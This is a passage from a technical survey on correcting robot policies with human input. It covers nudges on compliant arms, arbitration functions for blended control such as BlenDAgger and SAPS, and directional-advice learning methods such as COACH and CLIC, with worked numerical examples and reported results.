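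With a compliant arm, the same disagreement means the operator has to keep pushing. Holding the tool 6 mm from the policy's target takes 6 N for as long as the target stays put, which is easy at first but tedious if it lasts a minute.

Sometimes the resistance disappears because the nudge has solved the problem. If the operator moves a peg sideways until it sits over its hole, the new image may closely resemble demonstration images from just before insertion, and the policy then pushes the peg in without further help. Liu and colleagues intend the nudges in HiL-ResRL to work this way, steering the robot back to where the base policy's actions are sound instead of redoing the whole trajectory. A policy that predicts actions in chunks responds to the new image only in its next chunk, so a brief push may end before the policy starts to help.

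A residual policy that is already active adds a third command to those of the base policy and the operator. In HiL-ResRL, the human's nudge replaces the learned residual for as long as the operator gives any input, so the operator only has to correct the base policy. *Res-HIL* describes another method, Focus-Then-Contact, that times interventions to avoid conflict between human and policy. Without a rule like these, the operator may be correcting a policy whose behavior keeps changing. When Xu and colleagues updated their residual policy after every ten correction episodes, training became unstable and the operator had to make larger and larger corrections. Collecting all corrections on the unchanged base policy worked better. Nudges that grow from one session to the next are therefore a warning about the policy, even if the operator still completes the task.

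### Errors too large to nudge

Nudges work when the policy has the right plan but executes it slightly wrong. If the policy is reaching for the wrong mug and the other is 15 cm away, an operator pushing on an arm with a stiffness of 1000 N/m would need 150 N to hold the gripper over the other mug, about the force needed to lift 15 kg. A controller with a capped output can't move the gripper that far if the policy outputs absolute poses. An early nudge might shift the policy's next prediction toward the other mug if the policy has learned to grasp both, but the operator can't rely on that.

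A nudging setup therefore needs another way to handle situations that a nudge can't fix, such as the takeover mode of Li and colleagues. In HiL-ResRL, the operator can declare a failure and reset the attempt when the robot is deadlocked. Xu and colleagues' hardware can also switch to a takeover, which they used to compare data sources. To switch, the software discards the policy's queued commands and sets the stiffness to zero, so no spring pulls the arm toward the policy's target and the operator can move it freely.

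### Setting up and checking a nudge

Checks are easiest when a constant pose command replaces the policy. The operator pushes along each axis in turn and confirms that the arm moves in the expected direction. Hagenow and colleagues align the device's axes with the robot's as seen from the operator's position, so the operator doesn't have to rotate directions mentally.

If a compliant arm's stiffness is set to 1000 N/m, pulling on the tool with 10 N, measured with a luggage scale, should move it about 10 mm. When nobody is touching the arm, it should stay at its commanded pose. A force sensor that reads 1 N too high shifts the tool by 1 mm, and a 200-gram tool sags by 2 mm if the software doesn't subtract its weight. In the log, such an error can look like a small, constant correction.

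The stiffness is a compromise between making corrections easy and resisting contact forces from the task. At 300 N/m, a 10 N push moves the tool by 33 mm, but so does a 10 N contact force. At 3000 N/m, contact hardly moves the tool, but a 10 mm correction takes a tiring 30 N. Xu and colleagues chose a value that made intervention easy while the arm still tracked the policy accurately. A reasonable way to choose is to measure the typical error in a few failed attempts and pick a stiffness at which correcting it takes a force the operator can hold comfortably for several seconds.

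The limit on a summed nudge has to cover that typical error too. When commands are increments, the limit also has to exceed the policy's largest step. If the policy commands 10 mm per step and the operator can subtract at most 6 mm, the gripper still advances at least 4 mm per step, however hard the operator pushes the controller. A scale factor below 1 can cause this without anyone noticing. Hagenow and colleagues suggest tying the limit to how much the demonstrations varied, so that an accidental touch has little effect where the demonstrators all did the same thing. They add that the operator may need to override such a limit, because demonstrations can agree and still be wrong for a changed scene.

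Latency limits how small an error the operator can correct while the robot moves. The robot in *RFS* receives commands 10 times a second, so an input can wait up to 0.1 seconds before it has any effect. A gripper travelling at 100 mm per second covers 10 mm in that time, more than the correction in the running example. An operator can measure the total delay, including smoothing and the arm's response, by filming their hand and the gripper together and counting the frames between their movements. If the delay is too long for the task, slowing the policy near the critical moment is often easier than speeding up the electronics.

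With the policy running again, one short nudge followed by a release shows whether the displacement persists, fades at once or fades after the next prediction. Operators should know this before collecting data, because it determines whether they should tap or hold. In the log of the same test, the executed action should equal the policy action plus the nudge, except where the controller's limits clip the sum. This is easy to get wrong. In HiL-ResRL, the formula for the executed action multiplies the human input by the scale factor, but the algorithm listing adds it unscaled. A system that switches modes whenever the human input isn't exactly zero also needs a dead band, or a hand resting on the controller will count as a correction.

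The last test is whether the operator can stop the robot. In free space, at reduced speed and with nothing in the gripper, the software sends the largest command the policy can produce, and the operator tries to stop the arm and then reverse it. A summed controller with a high enough limit passes. A compliant arm may not, because the policy's target keeps moving away while the operator holds the tool. If the target recedes at 100 mm per second, the force on a 1000 N/m arm rises by 100 N every second, reaching 50 N after half a second. The operator can only hold that arm back briefly, so the software should freeze the policy's target once the force passes a threshold. The operator also needs an emergency stop within reach that works independently of the nudging software.

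## Blended control: deciding how much each side counts

On a compliant arm, stiffness determines how hard the policy resists a correction, and it usually stays fixed for a whole session. In blended control, the arbitration weight α has that role, and software can change it at every step. The operator can barely steer if α stays near 1, and takes over completely if it drops to 0 at the first touch. Most of the design work therefore goes into the arbitration function, which sets α.

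### Blending began as help for the user

Engineers blended commands long before anyone used the results as training data. Dragan and Srinivasa trace the idea to 1963, when Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's inputs were imprecise. In assistive teleoperation, the robot blends the user's input with its own prediction of what the user wants. If the prediction is right and the two count equally (α = 0.5), an input that is 10 mm off puts the robot 5 mm off.

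To make the prediction, the robot guesses the goal and then computes a motion toward it. The crudest method picks the object nearest to the user's current input. A better method considers the whole path so far and rules out objects for which that path would be a long detour.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested how strongly the robot should help. Eight students used body movements to steer a robot toward the farther of two objects. In a "timid" mode, α rose with the robot's confidence but levelled off before the robot had full control. In an "aggressive" mode, the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot predicted the wrong object. The aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but the experimenters had made the prediction wrong in half of the tasks. They estimated that this mode would be faster if the robot were wrong less than 16%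 of the time. Some users followed the robot's motion in the aggressive mode without realising that they weren't in control.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user. That advice needs care when the operator is correcting the robot, because the robot's side of the blend is the plan that looks wrong to the operator. A policy that errs in 5% of its steps may still be wrong in most of the steps where someone is correcting it, so a robot weight that suits assistance may be much too high for correction.

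### Fixed and adaptive weights

The simplest arbitration function is a constant. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes one that sets α to 0.5 whenever the operator's input exceeds a tiny threshold and to 1 otherwise. This is easy to build and to explain to operators, but it has two awkward effects. If the commands are increments, a very light touch halves the robot's speed, because the policy's share drops to one half and the operator adds almost nothing. And if both sides can command at most 10 mm per step, an operator pushing back with full force against a policy command of +10 mm only stops the robot.

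Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the operator can escape such a standstill unless the policy responds to every input with a command that exactly cancels it. The operator can usually get out by pushing sideways, for example, but the proof does not guarantee that the escape will be quick or convenient.

A weight can instead depend on whether the two commands agree. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that when the robot headed for the wrong object, users quickly pushed against its motion, and they suggested detecting this from the directions of the two motions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the commands point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The adaptive rule of Zhou and colleagues is

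$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

where θ is the angle between the commands. The policy gets 99.8% of the control when they agree, 50% at right angles and 0.2% when they are opposed.

The weight can also depend on confidence in the policy. In the assistive study, confidence grew as the robot approached the predicted goal, according to $c = \max(0, 1 - d/D)$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal and $D$ is a cutoff. With a cutoff of 40 cm, confidence is 0.75 when the gripper is 10 cm from the goal. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, train a network to set the weight from the probabilities of all the possible goals. If a user might be reaching for a large glass or a small pill bottle, the system should help little during the reach and more when the gripper has to line up with the bottle.

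They also prove that the best level of assistance falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as the surroundings get tighter. The second half follows almost directly from the proof's assumption that help is more valuable in tight spaces. The first half is more useful, but it concerns uncertainty about what the user wants, whereas an operator correcting a policy has to worry about whether the policy will act correctly.

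### BlenDAgger's arbitration function

BlenDAgger, the system built by Smith and colleagues, combines agreement, confidence and the size of the operator's push.

Agreement $S$ is the cosine similarity between the human command and the policy action. To compute the confidence $C$, the software uses the policy's image encoder to turn the current observation into a list of numbers, then measures its distance to the tenth-nearest observation in the training data. It rescales this distance to between 0 and 1 and subtracts it from 1, so a familiar scene gives a value near 1. The software recalibrates the scale after each round of data collection because the new corrections make more scenes familiar. The magnitude $M$ is the size of the operator's input as a fraction of a full push, capped at 1.

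The same S-shaped function then converts agreement and confidence into weights:

$$f(w, M) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10\,(w - M - 0.5)}}$$

The target for α is the product of the two:

$$\alpha^{\text{target}} = f(S, M)\cdot f(C, M)$$

Suppose the similarity is 0.9, the confidence 0.8 and the magnitude 0.2. For similarity, the bracket is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the function gives $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. For confidence, the bracket is 0.1, which gives 0.73. The product is 0.64, so the policy keeps about two thirds of the control.

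| Situation | Similarity | Confidence | Magnitude | Target α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light push, near agreement | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Light push, 45° apart | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Light push, right angles | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.001 |
| Light push, opposed | −1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | about 0 |
| Light push, unfamiliar scene | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Half push, near agreement | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
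| Full push, perfect agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 | below 0.0001 |

The function multiplies the two weights, so the policy keeps a large share of control only if the scene is familiar and the operator is pushing in roughly the same direction. Confidence alone isn't enough, because a policy can reach for the wrong mug in a familiar scene and still be highly confident. If the operator pulls the other way, the policy's share drops to almost zero. Both weights also depend on how hard the operator pushes, so a firm push overrides the policy whatever the other values are.

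A sudden change in α would surprise the operator, so the software moves only halfway to the target at each step:

$$\alpha_t = 0.5\,\alpha_{t-1} + 0.5\,\alpha_t^{\text{target}}$$

If the policy has full control and the target drops to 0, α falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125 over three steps, which leaves the operator with 87.5% of the control.

People rarely steer all six directions of movement at once, so BlenDAgger calculates a separate α for horizontal movement, height and rotation. An operator can slide the gripper sideways while the policy keeps lowering it. With a single α, a sideways push would also weaken the policy's downward motion, even though the operator had no objection to it.

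Height is a group with only one axis, so its cosine similarity can only be 1 or −1. Cosine similarity ignores speed, so a policy that moves too fast in the right direction counts as in perfect agreement. In the running example, the policy commands +10 mm where +4 mm is right. If a full push means 20 mm per step, the operator's +4 mm command has a magnitude of 0.2. With a confidence of 0.8, α settles at 0.70 and the gripper moves 8.2 mm. Pushing harder upward doesn't help much, because the operator is then commanding more than 4 mm, while the slightest downward push takes nearly all control away from the policy. If the scene is unfamiliar and the confidence is 0.3, the same +4 mm command produces a move of 4.1 mm. On a single axis, then, operators can slow a policy smoothly only when its confidence is low.

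During corrections, the average α was 0.50 for expert operators and 0.57 for novices, so the operator and the policy shared control. Averages that high suggest that operators pushed fairly gently, unless the averages include groups of axes that the operator wasn't touching. Smith and colleagues retrain the policy on the blended actions and report better policies than with HG-DAgger on four of five tasks.

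### How quickly the operator gains control

A smooth blend can still frustrate the operator if the robot takes too long to do what they ask. Smith and colleagues measured this delay in a simulated coffee-making task, using the median time from the start of an intervention until the executed action was within 20% of the operator's command in both direction and speed.

| Arbitration | Median time |
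|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 0.15 s |
| BlenDAgger, full function | 0.20 s |
| Without confidence | 0.28 s |
| Without similarity | 0.20 s |
| Without magnitude | 0.20 s |
| Confidence only | 0.33 s |
| Similarity only | 0.85 s |
| Magnitude only | 1.02 s |
| Fixed α of 0.5 | 1.15 s |

Smith and colleagues gave HG-DAgger the same smoothing at the start of each intervention, so it isn't instantaneous, and the adaptive blend adds only 0.05 seconds to a takeover. In their user study, novices even finished tasks faster with BlenDAgger.

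A fixed half-and-half blend gives the operator only half of the control, so the robot can match the operator's command only once the policy's own command is nearly the same. The 1.15 seconds is in effect the time the policy takes to reach that point. A gripper moving at 100 mm per second travels 115 mm in that time.

Confidence contributes most to the speed of the response. It is the only component whose removal slows it, and the only one that works reasonably well by itself. This is probably because operators tend to step in when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, so confidence is already low when they do. Similarity and magnitude would probably matter more in a task where the policy usually fails in familiar scenes, for instance by picking the wrong object. Anyone adapting the function should repeat the measurement on their own task, especially after changing the smoothing or the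 control rate.

### SAPS: blending at deployment without retraining

Zhou and colleagues returned to the original purpose of blending, getting the task done with a person in the loop. Their method, SAPS (Shared Autonomy for Policy Steering), leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and blends its commands with the operator's as the robot runs. They compared takeover, the fixed half-and-half blend and the cosine-similarity rule.

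SAPS handles the gripper separately. It uses whichever of the two commands closes the gripper more, so either the operator or the policy can start a grasp. The operator therefore can't open the gripper while the policy is commanding it to close.

Most of the tests used π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. An expert user worked through ten tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that moves objects around or changes the instruction.

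| Control | Success | Mean time | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 15.0% | 30.7 s | 0% |
| Teleoperation throughout | 98.8% | 46.0 s | 100% |
| Takeover | 93.2% | 13.2 s | 11.7% |
| Fixed blend, α = 0.5 | 92.6% | 11.1 s | 10.8% |
| Cosine-similarity blend | 97.4% | 13.0 s | 30.0% |

The times cover only successful attempts. Takeovers did about as well as the fixed blend, so blending itself added little. Nearly all of the improvement over the policy alone came from having a person step in briefly. The similarity rule succeeded slightly more often but needed almost three times as much human input.

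CALVIN is a simulated kitchen where the robot has to complete five subtasks in a row. π0.5 completed all five in 19 of 30 attempts by itself and in 23 of 30 with the similarity rule, with the operator active in 13.7% of steps. The difference could be due to chance. On a real arm, the policy alone succeeded in 50% of attempts at moving a marker, 25% at closing a drawer and 5% at opening a cabinet. On the same three tasks, the fixed blend succeeded in 100%, 80% and 100% of attempts, and the similarity rule in 100%, 100% and 95%. Plain teleoperation succeeded every time, and neither blend was significantly faster than teleoperation on the drawer or the cabinet.

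Zhou and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia who is an experienced robot operator. Of the four control methods, the fixed blend gave him the highest workload, both in simulation (68.3, against 39.2 for teleoperation) and on the real arm (44.2 against 27.5). He ranked teleoperation first in both settings. These results come from one person, who had no training with SAPS and didn't know which method was running, but they fit the slow response of a fixed blend in the BlenDAgger measurements.

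### When the average of two safe commands is unsafe

Suppose a box stands in the robot's path. The policy steers left around it and the operator steers right. Either command is safe, but their average leads straight into the box.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, states this objection with wheelchairs and vehicles in mind, and shows that no fixed choice of weights avoids it. With roughly equal weights, the robot hits the obstacle. If the policy has most of the weight, it overrides a safe human choice, and if the human has most of it, the policy doesn't help. Trautman also proves that linear blending is the best choice, by his own combined measure of safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator, when the robot and the operator each have a single sensible option. When either has several, in general it is not. The proof doesn't show how often a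 blend will fail, or how badly.

Adaptive weights change the angle at which the problem occurs but don't remove it. Suppose the two commands are equally large, the operator is pushing with a fifth of full force, and the policy's confidence is 0.8. When the commands are 60° apart, an equal blend heads for the box. The similarity rule in SAPS gives the policy 95% of the control, so the robot goes left against the operator's wishes. BlenDAgger gives the policy 9%, so the robot goes right. But the SAPS rule gives each side half the control at 90°, and BlenDAgger's function does so at about 39°. Any rule that shifts control smoothly from the policy to the human as they disagree more must produce an equal blend at some angle.

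Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their blends can run into obstacles this way. They advise pushing directly against the policy's motion, which gives the operator control under the similarity rule, and then going around. An attentive operator with a slow arm can usually do this, and in BlenDAgger pushing harder also works. But the operator first has to notice that the robot is going somewhere neither side intended. If the system retrains on executed actions, the actions from the seconds before the operator notices also become training examples of driving at the box.

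A collision guard that ignores seemingly unsafe human input can backfire when the operator has information the robot lacks. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) gives an example in which a crowd is waiting in front of a lift. The operator hears that the lift is about to arrive and steers the robot forward, knowing that the way will clear. The guard detects only the people in the way, so it ignores the operator and sends the robot to the side, where it gets caught in the crowd moving into the lift. The same could happen to a correction, since operators often step in because of something the policy's sensors or training don't cover.

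### Choosing between options instead of averaging

The alternatives to a weighted sum all search for a good action given what the operator wants. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) calls this indirect blending because the shared command comes from an optimisation.

Trautman proposes keeping several possible futures for the robot, the operator and any moving obstacles, and picking the most probable combination. The robot may prefer to go left, but if going right is also safe, an operator who steers right makes that the most probable option. He ran no experiments to test this in 2015, and the lift example is a thought experiment. The method also needs a probabilistic model of what the operator will do.

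Javdani and colleagues, as Farhadi and colleagues summarise their approach, treat the user's goal as hidden and optimise the robot's actions given the probabilities of all the goals. The robot can therefore help before it is sure which goal the user has. If two cups stand on the right, moving right is useful whichever one the user wants. Driving into a box is bad whatever the goal, so the robot avoids it. The drawback for corrections is that someone has to list the goals in advance, and many corrections concern how the robot moves instead of where it should end up.

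Newer systems use the policy's own generative model. A diffusion or flow-matching policy produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. In diffusion assistance, the software starts partway through this process, from the operator's command $u$ mixed with noise $\epsilon$:

$$a = (1-\gamma)\,u + \gamma\,\epsilon$$

With γ at 0, the robot carries out the operator's command unchanged, and with γ at 1, the policy acts alone. At values in between, the refining steps shift the command toward actions like those in the demonstrations. If the demonstrators passed the box on the left or right but never hit it, the resulting action should also go to one side, usually the side the operator was steering toward.

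*Assistron* (2026) describes a difficulty with applying this to a large pretrained policy. The policy refines 32 numbers together, but the robot executes only 8 of them, and the operator's command doesn't specify the rest. So *Assistron* starts with a complete sample from the policy and steers all 32 numbers toward the operator's command as the policy refines them. In a test of placing a grape in a drawer, this assisted the operator more smoothly than diffusion assistance did.

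These methods avoid the unsafe average by staying close to what the policy has learned. They work well for corrections if the policy knows a good way round the box but chose the other one. If the demonstrations never included the motion the operator wants, the generative model pulls the command back toward familiar behaviour. In that case, a method that can reduce the policy's weight to zero works better.

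## Directional advice: saying which way, but not how far

Takeovers, nudges and blends all require the operator to supply an amount, such as a complete command or a push of a certain strength. With directional advice, the operator only presses plus or minus, and the learning algorithm estimates the amount. A wrong estimate matters little at first, because the operator can press again, but it matters more once the algorithm has stored it as training data.

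### COACH

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar introduced the standard method, COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans), in 2015. After the robot acts, the operator can give a signal $h$ of −1, 0 (no advice) or +1 for each dimension of the action. The algorithm treats $h\,e$ as the error in the robot's action, where $e$ is the assumed error size, a step size the designer sets in advance.

COACH learns two functions at once, as Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, explain. One is the policy $\pi$, and the other is a model $H$ that predicts the operator's advice. Both are weighted sums of the same features $f(s)$, which are numbers that describe the state $s$:

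$$\pi(s) = \theta^\top f(s), \qquad H(s) = \psi^\top f(s)$$

After each signal, the algorithm updates the advice model with a learning rate $\beta$, then the policy:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \beta\,(h - H(s))\,f(s)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + |H(s)|\; h\, e\, f(s)$$

The signal $h$ sets the direction of the policy's step, and $H$ affects only its size. If the operator keeps pressing minus in similar states, $H$ approaches −1 and the policy takes almost the full step. If the signals alternate, $H$ stays near zero and the steps shrink. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (Wout, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that adds a small constant to $|H(s)|$ so that learning never stops completely.

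MacGlashan and colleagues use the name COACH for a different algorithm, which also has a neural-network version called DeepCOACH. According to Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, the user of this algorithm gives a reward signal. If the robot commands a gripper movement of +10 mm where +4 mm is right, the user can signal that the action was bad, but not that it should have been smaller.

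### Guessing the size of the error

Suppose first that the algorithm ignores $H$ and moves the command by the full assumed error each time. With a step of 3 mm, the operator presses minus twice and the command goes from 10 to 7 to 4 mm. With a step of 5 mm, the first minus takes it from 10 to 5 and a second takes it to 0. A plus brings it back to 5. The command can never reach 4, so the operator has to accept an error of 1 mm or keep switching between 5 and 0.

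The advice model reduces this problem. The example in the table below keeps the 5 mm step but scales it by $|H|$, with $\beta = 0.2$ and a single state. The operator presses a key whenever the command is more than 0.5 mm off.

| Signal | Advice model H | Step | New command |
|---|---|---|---|
| minus | −0.20 | 1.0 mm | 9.0 mm |
| minus | −0.36 | 1.8 mm | 7.2 mm |
| minus | −0.49 | 2.4 mm | 4.8 mm |
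| minus | −0.59 | 3.0 mm | 1.8 mm |
| plus | −0.27 | 1.4 mm | 3.2 mm |
| plus | −0.02 | 0.1 mm | 3.3 mm |
| plus | 0.19 | 0.9 mm | 4.2 mm |

The command still overshoots but then settles near 4 mm. The sixth signal has almost no effect because $H$ is passing through zero. The added constant in the version that Wout and colleagues describe would help here.

If two operators disagree about the right command and alternately press minus and plus, $|H|$ settles at about 0.11, and each signal moves the command by less than 0.6 mm. These small steps protect the policy from large swings. But one careful operator fine-tuning the command close to the target has the same effect on $H$, so the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases, and it may settle on a command that neither of the disagreeing operators wants.

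Advice can also be wrong because it comes late. By the time the operator presses the key, the robot may have moved to a different state. COACH has an optional module, the credit assigner, that accounts for this delay when matching a signal to earlier states.

### Deep COACH and its memory

COACH's designers had to choose the features by hand, which is hard for camera images. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the weighted sums with a neural network in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, Deep COACH, uses the action that the advice implies, $a^{\text{pol}} + h\,e$, as an ordinary training label.

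The network trains on the new label immediately, then on a random batch of earlier labels from a replay buffer, which replaces the advice model. A single training step moves the network's output only part of the way toward a label, so the size of the correction depends on both the learning rate and the assumed error size $e$. With $e$ set to 3 mm, one signal may move the command by much less than 3 mm.

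To test the buffer, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues used a simulated teacher that compared the robot's action with that of a well-trained policy and returned the sign of the difference. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and driving a simulated racing car. With a buffer, Deep COACH learned more from advice that was wrong 20% of the time than it did from perfect advice without a buffer. The buffers held only the latest 200 corrections for the pole and 1,000 for the car.

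Human teachers also did well. In about 75 minutes, one experienced teacher trained a racing policy that scored 903 on average, where 900 counts as solving the task. The reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison scored between 343 and 906. The team also used Deep COACH to train a small wheeled robot to follow a road from its own camera images, but did not compare the method with others on that task.

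The signals have to match how people think about the task. In the racing game, "forward" meant more accelerator and less brake, while "left" and "right" also reduced the accelerator. For the wheeled robot, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues converted separate wheel speeds into forward speed and turning, since few people can tell by watching a robot that its left wheel is too slow. Their 2019 version of Deep COACH also learns to compress images while the teacher gives advice, so it doesn't need the separate image-collection session that the first version did.

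### Using uncertainty to set the step

Wout and colleagues replaced COACH's weighted sums with Gaussian processes, which are models that give an uncertainty along with each prediction. Their Gaussian Process Coach sets the step to

$$r = \sigma_p(s) + \sigma_h(s, a) + c$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the policy's uncertainty in this state, $\sigma_h$ is the advice model's uncertainty about this action in this state, and $c$ is a small constant. The new target for the policy is $a^{\text{pol}} + r\,h$.

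The advice model now takes both the state and the action as inputs. With only the state as input, "lower" at +10 mm and "higher" at +1 mm would contradict each other, but they are compatible once the action is included. Repeated advice in the same direction moves the command to values that nobody has commented on, so the uncertainty and the steps stay large. When the advice alternates, the command returns to values that have already received advice, and the steps shrink. The software can also prompt the operator for advice based on the uncertainty.

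Wout and colleagues compared their method with COACH on simulated control tasks, using both simulated and human teachers. They report that their method learned faster, reached better final performance and handled wrong advice better.

### Advice about the state instead of the action

An operator may find it easier to indicate that the gripper should be further left than to indicate which joints should turn. Jauhri and colleagues extended COACH to accept this kind of advice, which concerns the robot's state rather than its actions. The software then has to find an action that produces the requested change, and sometimes there isn't one. Jin, Murphey and colleagues avoid state corrections in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020), partly because a robot with fewer controls than directions of movement may be unable to carry them out. A quadrotor, for example, can't move sideways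 without tilting first.

### Why stored advice goes stale

Advice describes an improvement on the action the robot took at the time. Suppose each press of minus creates a label 3 mm below the current command. A press at +10 mm creates the label +7 mm, and a second press, at +7 mm, creates the label +4 mm. If the policy now correctly commands +4 mm and the software replays both labels, the older label raises the command again. A network that minimises squared error on the two labels commands their average, +5.5 mm.

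Smaller steps avoid overshooting but leave more outdated labels. With a 1 mm step, the operator needs six signals to get from 10 mm to 4 mm, and the stored labels are 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, which average 6.5 mm.

A simple remedy is to delete old advice. Wout and colleagues overwrite the most similar stored example when the policy is already fairly certain in the current state. Deep COACH keeps a short buffer, but a policy trained only on recent corrections can overfit to the latest attempts. Lopez Bosque's batched version of Deep COACH instead learns to predict the advice from the state and the action. Before each update, it predicts what the operator would advise about the policy's current action and builds a new label from that, so the method depends on accurate predictions.

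### Advice as a set of acceptable actions

In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li and colleagues keep the old advice but change its interpretation. A minus at +10 mm doesn't mean that 7 mm is right. It rules out 10 and suggests that the right command is somewhere below it. Their method, CLIC, therefore trains the policy toward a set of acceptable actions. The simplest set contains every action that is closer to the label than to the robot's own action:

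$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \{a : \|a - a^{\text{pol}}\| \ge \|a - (a^{\text{pol}} + e\,h)\|\}$$

The boundary is halfway between the robot's action and the label. For the first minus, with an action of 10 mm and a label of 7 mm, every command up to 8.5 mm is acceptable. The second minus, with an action of 7 mm and a label of 4 mm, lowers the limit to 5.5 mm. If the policy later commands +1 mm and the operator presses plus, the label is again 4 mm, and every command from 2.5 mm up is acceptable. Together, the three signals allow 2.5 to 5.5 mm. This range includes the correct 4 mm, so the old advice doesn't pull the policy away from it.

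The assumed error size still matters. If $e$ were 14 mm, the first minus would create the label −4 and put the boundary at 3 mm, so the set would exclude the right command. In this example, that happens only when the assumed error is more than twice the true error.

On several axes, the simple set accepts half of all possible actions, so the learner gains little from it. CLIC therefore combines many such sets into a cone that opens in the direction of the advice. A narrow cone is more informative but requires accurate advice. The cone's full opening angle has to be at least twice the largest error in direction, or the cone may miss the right action. In a simulated task with errors of 45°, success fell when the angle was below 90°. With accurate advice, it fell when the angle exceeded 120°.

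Even a narrow cone contains bad actions. After the first minus in the example, −100 mm is acceptable too. CLIC therefore takes the current policy's probabilities and reweights them by how well each action fits the set:

$$\pi^{\text{target}}(a \mid s) \propto p(a \in \hat{\mathcal{A}} \mid a, s)\;\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Because the target starts from the current policy, it gives little weight to extreme actions that the policy would rarely choose. Performance was much worse when Li and colleagues weighted all the actions in the set equally.

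They tested direction-only advice on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped object to a target, putting a square nut on a peg, moving a can, and lifting an object with two arms.

| Task | CLIC, energy-based policy | CLIC, Gaussian policy | Batched Deep COACH | Diffusion policy on point labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 85.3% | 73.3% | 52.0% | 6.0% |
| Square nut | 94.0% | 6.5% | 24.3% | 0% |
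| Can | 98.3% | 89.0% | 69.3% | 0% |
| Two-arm lift | 95.5% | 92.0% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Average | 93.3% | 65.2% | 39.3% | 1.5% |

An energy-based policy can assign high probability to several separate actions, while the Gaussian policy's distribution has only one peak. The diffusion policy could also represent several peaks, but it treated each label as exactly correct and almost always failed.

When the simulated teacher supplied complete, accurate actions instead of directions, the energy-based version of CLIC succeeded 95.4% of the time on average. With directions alone, its success rate was about two percentage points lower, and it converged after about 43,400 steps instead of 31,200. The Gaussian version's success rate fell much further on the nut task, from 63.4% to 6.5%.

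These conditions favoured directional advice. The scripted teacher gave the exact direction on up to 14 axes at once, and could do so at every second step. It gave advice only when the action was off by more than 0.2 on the robot's action scale. The assumed error size was also 0.2, so no label overshot the right action. Human operators can't give such precise directions, and a designer usually won't know the smallest error an operator will bother to correct.

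A human teacher trained a real robot arm in two tests. In the first, the arm had to catch a ball swinging on a string, which was too fast for the teacher to demonstrate with the available controls. The teacher instead advised on the arm's movement and the gripper separately. After 74 minutes of training, the robot always caught the ball within two attempts, and on the first attempt 40% of the time. In the second test, the arm had to pour marbles from a bottle into a bowl. The teacher gave complete corrective actions for the first 16 episodes and directional advice after that, and success rose from 60% at episode 26 to 90% by episode 41. Neither test included a competing method, so the results show that the approach can work, but not how much the sets contributed.

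Schmittle and colleagues had used a similar idea for advice such as "avoid doors". Their simulated car chose among 64 short paths, and after the advice, all paths that stayed further from the doors than the car's own choice counted as equally acceptable. The operator's direction applies to a property of the motion instead of an axis of the robot, which may make it easier to put into words.

### From single actions to action chunks

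CLIC treats each command separately. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, extend the sets to action chunks. They use takeovers, where the operator supplies an amount, so the acceptable actions form a ball around the human command:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \{a : \|a - a^{\text{hum}}\| \le r\,\|a^{\text{hum}} - a^{\text{pol}}\|\}$$

The designer sets $r$ between 0 and 1. If the policy proposes +10 mm, the human commands +4 mm and $r$ is 0.5, every command from +1 to +7 mm is acceptable. The ball shrinks as the policy's proposal gets closer to the human's command. When $r$ is 0, only the human command is acceptable, as in ordinary behavioural cloning.

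For a chunk, the software builds one ball per time step, and each command must fall inside the ball for its step. The size of each ball depends on the policy's shadow prediction for that step. CLIC's training rule uses explicit probabilities, which a diffusion model doesn't give, so the software generates sample chunks that stay inside the balls and close to the current policy, then trains the model to imitate them. Li and colleagues report better policies than with standard training, especially when the human data are noisy.

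A ball is the wrong shape for directional advice. If the robot's command is +10 mm and the operator gives a minus, a 3 mm step produces the label 7 mm. With $r$ at 0.5, the ball runs from 5.5 to 8.5 mm, which excludes 4 mm even though that also fits the advice. In CLIC's experiments, balls built from direction-only advice led to 0% success on all four tasks. Chunks also make a plus or minus ambiguous, because the operator may be reacting to the current command or to the whole movement. The results for Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy don't settle how to handle this ambiguity, because they come from takeovers, which supply a human command at every step.

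### Using directions to infer what the operator wants

Jin and colleagues use directions to learn an objective instead of a policy. Their robot has a model of its own dynamics and plans a motion by minimising a cost. The designer lists the features that may affect the cost, such as joint angles or effort, and the robot has to learn the weight of each:

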